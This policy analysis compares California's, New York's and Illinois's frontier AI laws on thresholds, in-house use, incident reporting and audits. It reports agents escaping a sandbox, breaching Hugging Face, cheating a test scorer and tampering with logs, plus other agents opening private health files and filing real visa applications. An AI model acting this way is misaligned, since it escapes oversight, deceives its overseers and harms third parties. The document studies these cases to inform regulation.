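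DeepSeek's results from January 2025 show that a model well below the threshold could come close to the best models of the time. But a model that was strong in mathematics then is far behind the best models of late 2026, so the results don't establish that a model below the threshold can still come close. This is hard to check because many developers keep the amount of computation they use secret.

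The events of 2026 suggest that risk depends on much more than the size of a training run. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed mainly in their safeguards, so measuring training computation could hardly have distinguished them. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, is one of the company's smaller models.

Still, the threshold can be a rough measure of risk, because it only determines which companies must look for danger with their own tests. If it covers a harmless model, the company has to do some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation might then be needed.

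Testing models' abilities directly would avoid some of these errors, and the classified federal threshold for hacking works that way. But someone would first have to test every model that might be dangerous, including those of small companies, which would burden the firms that lawmakers wanted to spare. A sensible compromise would be to keep the computation threshold and also cover any smaller model that reaches a published score on tests of dangerous abilities.

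A fixed threshold also covers too many models as computation gets cheaper. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be well behind the best models of their time. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that the law might eventually cover more developers. The threshold could therefore include ordinary models and still miss dangerous ones that need less computation.

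### Who can change the numbers

In all three states, only the legislature can change the thresholds. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power before passing the bill.

The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature. It cannot update the definitions itself, although Curl said it could. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training computation is easy for companies to predict but hard for outsiders to verify. The department must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

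The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Its first report is due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report as filed, and no report or change to either number was known by early December.

New York's new AI office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, and could probably use them to settle how to count reinforcement learning or someone else's training run. It would have a weak legal case for replacing a number that the legislature wrote into the statute. Ziosi and colleagues listed which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. If California raises its threshold while New York and Illinois keep theirs, a developer could be exempt in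 California but still covered in the other two states.

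## Use inside the company before release

California, New York and Illinois all tie the public report on a new model to its release. A developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally for a year without publishing a report on it. During that year, a large developer must still follow its general safety framework and send state offices confidential summaries of its risk assessments. The federal order has no provision on in-house use.

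### Why in-house use is a separate risk

Members of the public can ask a chatbot for something harmful, but a company's engineers can also give a model access to the company's internal systems. They may let an unreleased model edit the code that will train its successor, start experiments on thousands of processors, and hold credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open those systems. A legal citation invented by a model causes a problem for one user, but a security check it weakens in the training code could affect every model the company builds afterwards.

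*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes in-house use as "upstream" of release. When a company uses its best model to speed up its own research, decisions that no outsider can examine affect which products it releases and how soon. The paper concludes that the public should care about in-house use even if every released product is safe.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, expects companies to use the most advanced future systems in-house before anyone else has them. One of the main risks it covers is scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model with credentials could do far more than one confined to a chat window. The report also considers how unregulated in-house use could affect society's preparedness for advanced systems. In April 2025 it found almost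 no governance of internal deployment. SB 53, signed that September, has only partly changed this.

In-house use has some safety advantages. The users are few and know the model's faults, and the company can switch the model off without asking anyone. But a company may run a model in-house with fewer safeguards than its customers get, and a few employees can start many agents (copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own, using software tools). Both happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

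### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security holes. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment that was supposed to have no open connection to the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some safeguards so the test would show the models' full abilities. Of the two models involved, a research prototype did most of the damage and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of employees used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

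The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent needed online files to fill in a spreadsheet but could not reach them. It tried to get out through an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On 12 May an agent that lacked a different file deliberately left a note in the store, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity.

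On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. OpenAI then found the administrator-level break-in, took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped the significance of the message board.

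A day later the agents had built a new message board by another method and were back on the internet. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the others. On 11 July agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's live systems, and in under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one part of those systems to administrator-level access in several. By the time the attack ended on 13 July, they had downloaded four private collections of code.

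METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 7 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research.

The agents were trying to get a good score. OpenAI reports that the agents inferred Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. The outside investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and also tried to tamper with logs. These accounts describe agents pursuing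 an ordinary goal very persistently, and nothing in them suggests a grudge against Hugging Face or a long-term plan.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research network, and on 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day, a week after the attack had ended, and informed the public on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026).

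Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company partly agrees, writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". However, nearly everything the public knows about those signals comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. This left out the events of May and June. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

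OpenAI also claims in its report that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company's paying customers were using a better-supervised system than its researchers.

OpenAI then shut down the prototype. By 23 July it had reportedly stopped all work that used the prototype's model family, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had overlooked. OpenAI says it will let models resume work case by case, under tighter network limits and monitoring. It also paused, and later restored, in-house use of a long-horizon model, which is built to work on a single task for a long time. No state law sets conditions for bringing a model back into use, so the company decides, subject to any commitments in its own safety framework.

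### What it means to "deploy" a model

The report each state requires for a new model is due before or when the developer deploys it. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it "available to a third party", who may use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. A company's own employees are not third parties in the ordinary sense, so giving them a model isn't deployment, however many of them use it, and the report isn't due unless the model is made available to someone outside the company.

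California and New York have the same exception for outsiders who mainly develop or evaluate the model, but the Illinois General Assembly widened it to cover "researching" the model too. If a developer lends an unreleased model to a university group that studies how it reasons, that isn't deployment in Illinois, but in California the developer would have to argue that the study counts as evaluation. Lending the same model to a biology group for work on proteins would be deployment in all three states, because the group would be using the model to research something else.

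None of the laws defines "third party", so it is somewhat unclear whether contractors and sister companies count. The laws include affiliates' revenue in a developer's total for the revenue test, but they don't say whether an affiliate is a third party. If it isn't, a conglomerate could let its advertising, cloud and phone businesses use an unreleased model without publishing a report. A state attorney general could argue that a separate company is a third party in ordinary legal language. That seems the better reading, though no court is known to have ruled on it.

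### What the laws require for in-house models

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". A firm promise in the framework to keep certain models off the internet would be binding.

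The law does not define "extensively". One company might write that extensive use begins when half its engineers use the model, while another might write that it begins when the model can change live code. OpenAI's prototype had few users, so it would not have met the first definition even while it was running hundreds of agents.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" arising from their own use of their models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. The word "any" weakens the duty, because a developer that made no assessment in a quarter has nothing to summarise. The law also does not specify the contents of a summary, so developers could apparently leave out the model's name, the number of agents they run and the systems those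 agents can reach.

The office may show the summaries only to staff who need to see them, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 gives the office no power to order a company to change or stop anything because of a summary. It is also unclear whether the office may pass on an alarming summary. The law lists the reports that officials may forward to the federal government and other agencies, and the list includes incident reports and employees' reports but not these summaries.

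New York and Illinois started from the same text and changed several details.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Schedule other than every three months | The developer sets it and informs the office | The developer requests it and the office must agree | The developer sets it and informs the agency and the attorney general; the agency may have to agree |
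| Passing summaries to other officials | No express power | Allowed; the office must consider informing the attorney general | No express power |
| First summaries due under the law | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Apparently from 1 January 2027 |
| Filing needed before in-house work in the state | None | Statement of ownership and contacts | Statement of ownership and contacts |

New York's version is the strongest. The State Senate text lets the new office refuse a slow schedule and share a worrying summary with other officials, so a report of serious danger is less likely to stay within one agency. The Illinois wording on schedules is unclear because "agreed upon by the Agency" could apply to the whole schedule or only to later updates.

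The Illinois start date is also uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The clause on in-house summaries has no date of its own, so it presumably applies from that date, a year before the framework duty.

The last row of the table lists the only requirement in the three laws that a company must meet before it starts in-house work. The statement describes only the company and its owners, so officials would learn nothing from it about a new model or what the company's engineers do with it.

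### Six months in-house, then release

Suppose a large developer has engineers in all three states. It assesses a new model in January 2027, gives its engineers access on 1 February, and releases the model to partners and the public on 1 August. It has already published its framework, sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter, and has no incident to report. The table shows whom the developer must inform and what would change if it never released the model.

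| Date | Event | If released on 1 August | If never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Filing duties begin in New York and Illinois | Both states, about the company | Both states, about the company |
| 1 February | Engineers start using the model | Nobody | Nobody |
| 31 March | First quarter ends | Three state offices, in a confidential summary | Three state offices, in a confidential summary |
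| 30 June | Second quarter ends | The same offices, if there is a new assessment | The same offices, if there is a new assessment |
| 1 August | Planned release | The public, in a report on the model | Nobody |
| 30 September and later | Each quarter ends | The same offices, if there is a new assessment | The same offices, if there is a new assessment |

Officials first hear about the risks of in-house use 58 days after the engineers start using the model, and the public first hears about the model after 181 days. But if the company told California it would report every six months, and that schedule was reasonable, the Office of Emergency Services would hear nothing until 30 June, 149 days after the start. New York's office could insist on the earlier date.

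All the dates before August come too late to prevent harm from the first weeks of use. The agents at OpenAI took only five days to get from the new message board to Hugging Face's private code. An attack like that could start and finish before a company sent its next quarterly summary, even if the summary was honest and detailed.

If the company never releases the model, it never has to tell the public that the model exists, even if it uses the model for years to write code and design its successors. If all the company's engineers and computers were in California, New York's office might not be told either, because the RAISE Act applies only to models with a link to New York.

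For example, SB 53 never required a public report on OpenAI's prototype, although the law applied to the model throughout, assuming its training took more than 10^26 FLOP. The public found out about the model because its agents had broken into another company.

Even the confidential summaries might not have covered the agents responsible, because none of the three laws defines internal use. ExploitGym was a test, and the message board began in training runs, so OpenAI could say it was developing the prototype rather than using it. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's "development", but the duty to send summaries mentions only internal use.

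Another problem is the high threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A company could have concluded in good faith that its cyber tests carried no such risk, reported this to the state on time, and still lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Proposals for closing the gap

The earliest a law could apply is before training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recalls that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required a developer to have a safety and security protocol before it began training a frontier model. That duty would have covered even a model that nobody planned to release. But a developer writing a protocol before training has to guess what the model will be able to do, so the protocol would need updating as soon as test results came in.

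A legislature could also keep the report now required at release and add a confidential version, due before engineers start using the model for real work. In the example above, officials would get the confidential version by 1 February and the public would get its version on 1 August. This would add little work for a careful company, since it would have made the assessment anyway. The law would still have to specify when real work begins.

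Research is hard to separate from deployment inside a company, because engineers often learn about an unfinished model by giving it useful work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* treats this unclear boundary as a gap in the rules, since deployment is regulated but research is exempt, and a company could avoid its duties entirely by calling a working system research. The unclear boundary is also an argument against regulating in-house use at all, because a rule that covered every trial would overwhelm officials with reports about models that last only a week.

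A rule based on which systems a model can access would be easier to apply than one based on what its users intend. For example, a company might have to notify the state before it gives a model credentials for live systems or lets it change code that other people depend on. The company's access records would show when it did so. Such a rule would not have covered the agents in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had never given them open access to the internet. Tests of dangerous abilities need separate rules on how securely a company must contain the models and who must monitor them.

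Such rules could slow safety research. Researchers test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so a law that required a finished risk assessment before any test would be circular. OpenAI also has a reasonable explanation for removing safeguards during ExploitGym, since a test with all of them on would have shown how well the safeguards worked but little about the model. But rules on containment would avoid this problem, because a company can secure a sandbox without knowing how capable the model is. The break-in also slowed research, because OpenAI had to disable ExploitGym and did not automatically restart even its lower-risk cyber tests.

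Companies would probably also object that reports on unreleased models reveal trade secrets, such as next year's products or their training methods. This objection is strong against publishing the reports but much weaker against sending them to officials in confidence, which all three states already require. The remaining risk is that someone steals the reports from a state office, and it grows with the amount of detail in them. A summary could describe what a model can do and what it has access to without explaining how the company trained it.

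METR has proposed independent investigations after serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators would find out which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The investigators would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts sooner.

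The Hugging Face review took six days on site and covered one week of events that OpenAI had selected. Under METR's proposal, investigators would presumably have gone back to the training runs in May, where the message board began. Such an investigation starts only after an incident, though it might prevent another. The permanent outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could notice problems earlier because they would work inside the companies before a model's release, but no law requires either company to keep them.

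Ziosi and colleagues also consider future AI that fully automates the research and development of its successors, a prospect that some bills in Congress address too. Much of that work would take place inside companies, possibly on models that customers never see. They want California to prepare for this. The confidential summaries will be of little use unless someone at the Office of Emergency Services can tell a thorough assessment from a weak one. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works there.

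## Reporting safety incidents

As of December 2026, California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York and Illinois will require the same from 1 January 2027. All three laws define these incidents narrowly. On the known facts, no report was due when an OpenAI agent opened private files on an Australian health portal, or when Anthropic's test models filed 20 visa applications with the State Department. The Trump administration has demanded reports of much milder events than the states cover, but no statute requires those reports.

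### What counts as a critical safety incident

The same four events appear almost word for word in SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and in the laws of New York and Illinois.

| Event | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
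| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

Weight theft or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious. Without an injury, even a very alarming event may not count. If a criminal group stole the weights of a model that can guide a chemist through making a nerve agent, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt, even if the group was already buying chemicals.

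California's legislature wrote in the findings of SB 53 that timely reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and New York's law has nearly the same sentence. Reporting a stolen model only after the first injury fits badly with that purpose, because by then most of the time in which a warning would have been useful has passed.

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But this deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't cover the stolen weights either. It would mostly apply when an incident has already injured someone and more people are in danger.

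Deception is the only event a developer may have to report before any harm occurs. The model must have deceived its own developer, so lying to a customer or a government website doesn't count. Deception during a test designed to bring it out is also exempt. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in came closer to this definition than most because they tried to tamper with logs, though OpenAI could argue that their actions didn't make a catastrophe of the size the law covers more likely.

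### Deadlines and recipients

The states differ more on how fast a developer must report and to whom.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
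| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Can the public request the report? | No | No | No |
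| First anonymised summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the 72-hour deadline differs markedly from California's law. The deadline's starting point may matter as much as its length. Suppose an AI agent ignores its instructions on 1 March 2027 and switches off the ventilation in a customer's warehouse, injuring a worker. By 3 March the developer's engineers have the logs and know about the injury, but the company's lawyers do not finish their investigation until 20 March.

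In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by 6 March, because the engineers already knew enough on 3 March. California's SB 53 doesn't define discovery, so the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 March and had until 4 April to report it. A state lawyer would probably answer that the company discovered it on 3 March and had to report by 18 March.

A report can be short. The state forms must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report, so the laws don't expressly require it to correct a first account that turns out to have understated the incident.

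The reporting sections also don't require the developer to tell those affected by an incident. California and Illinois officials may pass reports to the federal government, and New York's office may share them with other government bodies, but the state might never notify a company whose systems an AI agent had entered.

Members of the public can also report incidents. Officials must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. This could matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim noticed the attack before the developer understood its part in it.

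The first official count of incidents is due in 2027, when California must start publishing anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents its office has reviewed. A low number would be weak evidence that models are safe, because so few events qualify as incidents. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues write that one of California's important early choices is how to triage information about AI incidents. They also want the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious ones.

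### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

Only California's law was in force. It covers a frontier developer's models and does not limit reports to harm inside the state, so OpenAI would not be exempt just because the portal was Australian. But the incident involved no known injury, no damage near $1 billion and no theft of OpenAI's weights. Opening someone else's files does not count as deceiving OpenAI, so the company would have had to report the incident only if the agent had also deceived its monitoring in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Nothing known about the case suggests that it did.

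If the incident had qualified, the report would have been due between 16 August and 15 September, depending on which day in August OpenAI discovered the incident. A 72-hour deadline would have ended on 3 September at the latest, a week before OpenAI told Australia.

An AI agent opening private health records can matter a great deal to the people they describe, even if nobody is physically hurt. Privacy laws may cover such a case separately, but they are designed to protect those people, not to help AI regulators find out why the agent opened the files or whether the same model might do it elsewhere.

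### The visa applications

Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications during tests. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

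This wasn't a critical safety incident either. The model had left its test environment, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the incomplete forms caused neither. The exemption for tests doesn't matter here because it applies only to the deception clause. California's 15-day reporting deadline therefore never started. If the case had qualified, the 15 days would have started when Anthropic discovered the applications, possibly months after the first one in May.

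Another Anthropic incident shows how long discovery can take. The false homicide tip reached the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer writes that the police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Yet Anthropic would have met a 15-day deadline counted from detection, and would have needed to act only slightly faster to meet a 72-hour one.

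Shorter deadlines therefore do little to reduce the longest part of such a delay. A company that monitors its agents badly discovers fewer incidents and discovers them later, so it has fewer reports to file and they are due later. The safety frameworks partly correct for this, because large developers must describe how they identify critical safety incidents and then follow that description. But this duty also covers only the four events in the definition.

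### From a federal demand to a reporting process

President Trump established the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor.

On 9 October, after Anthropic had disclosed the visa applications, the task force demanded that AI developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders added that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Accounts of the demand mention no statute that requires these reports, and without one the demand is not legally binding.

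The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Michael was to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Members also agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account that Stan cites.

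On 9 October the task force described reporting as an obligation. Eight days later, however, Clayton gave the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). His remark suggests that no general federal duty to report existed, because the task force would otherwise have had little reason to consider creating one.

Clayton also rejected the idea that a developer could avoid responsibility because its model had acted on its own. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites. This is a statement of policy, and a court would still have to base that responsibility on an existing law.

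At the end of 2026, California law required developers to report critical safety incidents. The federal government demanded reports of AI incidents, but federal law generally didn't require them. Some federal laws may require a report about a particular event, such as a breach of protected data, and some bills in Congress would specifically require AI developers to report incidents. Developers also have practical reasons to comply with the federal demand, since the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.

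### The October practices

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. Hoefer explains that the practices define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises the limits its operator has set, including security measures and rules that preserve human oversight. An incident can meet this definition without affecting anyone outside the company.

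In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, someone attacks a computer system or its information. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, a method called prompt injection, the agencies don't treat the resulting action as primarily a control incident. The reporting system assigned to Michael is meant to be broader and include jailbreaks and hacks.

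| Event | Reportable under the state laws? | Control incident under the federal practices? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare files | No, on the known facts | Yes, if the agent significantly exceeded its instructions and limits |
| Visa applications | No | Very likely |
| Theft of weights by outsiders | Only if it causes death or injury | No, because the model is the target |
| Jailbreak by a user | Only if it leads to one of the four events | No, because a person directed it |

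The agencies also define a control near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Suppose an agent finds a way onto the open internet but a filter blocks it. No state law would require a report, but investigators could learn almost as much from the attempt as from an escape. If several companies reported similar attempts, the agencies could tell which safeguards keep failing and which stop the agents.

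Following the practices involves much more than filling in a state form. Under them, a developer should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and strengthen its controls before resuming work. It can also share information about incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. A company can skip all of these steps without breaking a rule, which is an obvious weakness.

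A state could give federal guidance some legal force. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and breaking that standard becomes a violation of SB 53. New York allows this too, but still requires copies of the reports. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. The October practices would probably not qualify even in California unless they set a reporting deadline comparable to the state's.

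### Protection for companies that report

A good incident report can also be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. It may show what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to keep the report short and send it as late as the law allows.

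The state laws protect reports from public records requests, but their reporting sections don't give developers immunity for what they reveal. In Illinois, the report goes to the attorney general, who can also sue the developer. New York's office must consider sharing its reports with the state attorney general. This legal risk may make developers less likely to treat a borderline event as reportable.

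According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and perhaps longer, for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The agencies heard that their old standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information. This account should be treated with caution because it comes from a software vendor's blog and relies on an unnamed official. It also dates the meeting to 14 November, a Saturday, but calls it a Thursday meeting.

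Emergent calls the advice a "safe harbor", a legal term for conduct that the law protects from liability. The term is too strong for advice to agencies, because an agency might still act and federal advice does not stop a state attorney general or an injured person from suing. The advice also concerned voluntary reports, which is hard to reconcile with the task force's claim in October that reporting was an obligation.

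Developers that report incidents have a good case for some legal protection. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications itself, and the task force responded with a public warning to the whole industry. Another developer with a similar incident could conclude that it is safer to stay silent. Hoefer notes that research by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends encouraging candid, early reports and extending reporting to near-misses. Protection does the least harm for near-misses, because no victim loses a claim to compensation.

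The case for protecting companies from liability when they report incidents is much weaker once someone has been harmed. If a report removed all liability, a company could run agents carelessly, report the damage promptly and leave the victims uncompensated. Voluntary reporting makes this worse, because a company can report the incidents for which it most wants protection and withhold those that nobody else is likely to discover.

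Aviation has a workable compromise. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The reports go to NASA because it doesn't punish pilots, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns.

A similar rule for AI could protect developers that promptly report near-misses, while leaving them liable for harm and for incidents they hide. The rule would need a separate deadline for telling the people affected. The Philadelphia police, for instance, needed to know that the homicide tip was false long before anyone could finish a root-cause analysis.

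## Audits, penalties and protection for insiders

A developer that files no incident reports may have had no incidents, or it may have missed or hidden them. To find out which, a state depends on auditors, employees, outsiders who read the company's published documents, and its own lawyers. Illinois's law is the first in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers, but they don't begin until 2028. No state is known to have collected a fine under any of the three frontier laws, although California has sued OpenAI under older laws.

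### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had read OpenAI's own documents. In early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which SB 53 obliges the company to follow. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

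OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found such autonomy in the model. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also doubted the tests, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy measures.

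The Midas Project's best argument is that SB 53 makes it easy for a company that finds its framework ambiguous to rewrite it before a release. If the company may instead interpret the ambiguity in its own favour on release day, the duty to follow the framework means much less. No court has ruled on this. California's Department of Justice told Fortune it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no action over GPT-5.3-Codex was publicly known by early December.

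### Annual audits in Illinois

An audit would have settled only half of that dispute. An auditor would read the framework, decide what it required of a model with high cyber ability, and check whether OpenAI had done it. But to find out whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, someone would have to test the model, for example by giving it tasks that take days and measuring how far it got alone. A company with a harmless model could also fail its audit if it had skipped the tests it promised.

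Illinois requires only the audit. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a large developer must "annually retain" an outside auditor from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could hire its first auditor in late 2028 and receive the report in 2029.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which covers the safety framework, the reports on new models, the confidential summaries on in-house use and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would review incident reporting mainly as part of the framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

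The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the company's reasons for them, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The auditor must also disclose the methods used and any conflicts of interest. The company must provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to do all the reading on its premises.

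Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company may also redact the version that officials ask to see. However, another clause shields any unredacted audit reports the officials hold from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected them to obtain some. The act does not explain how they would do so, and the attorney general might need a subpoena.

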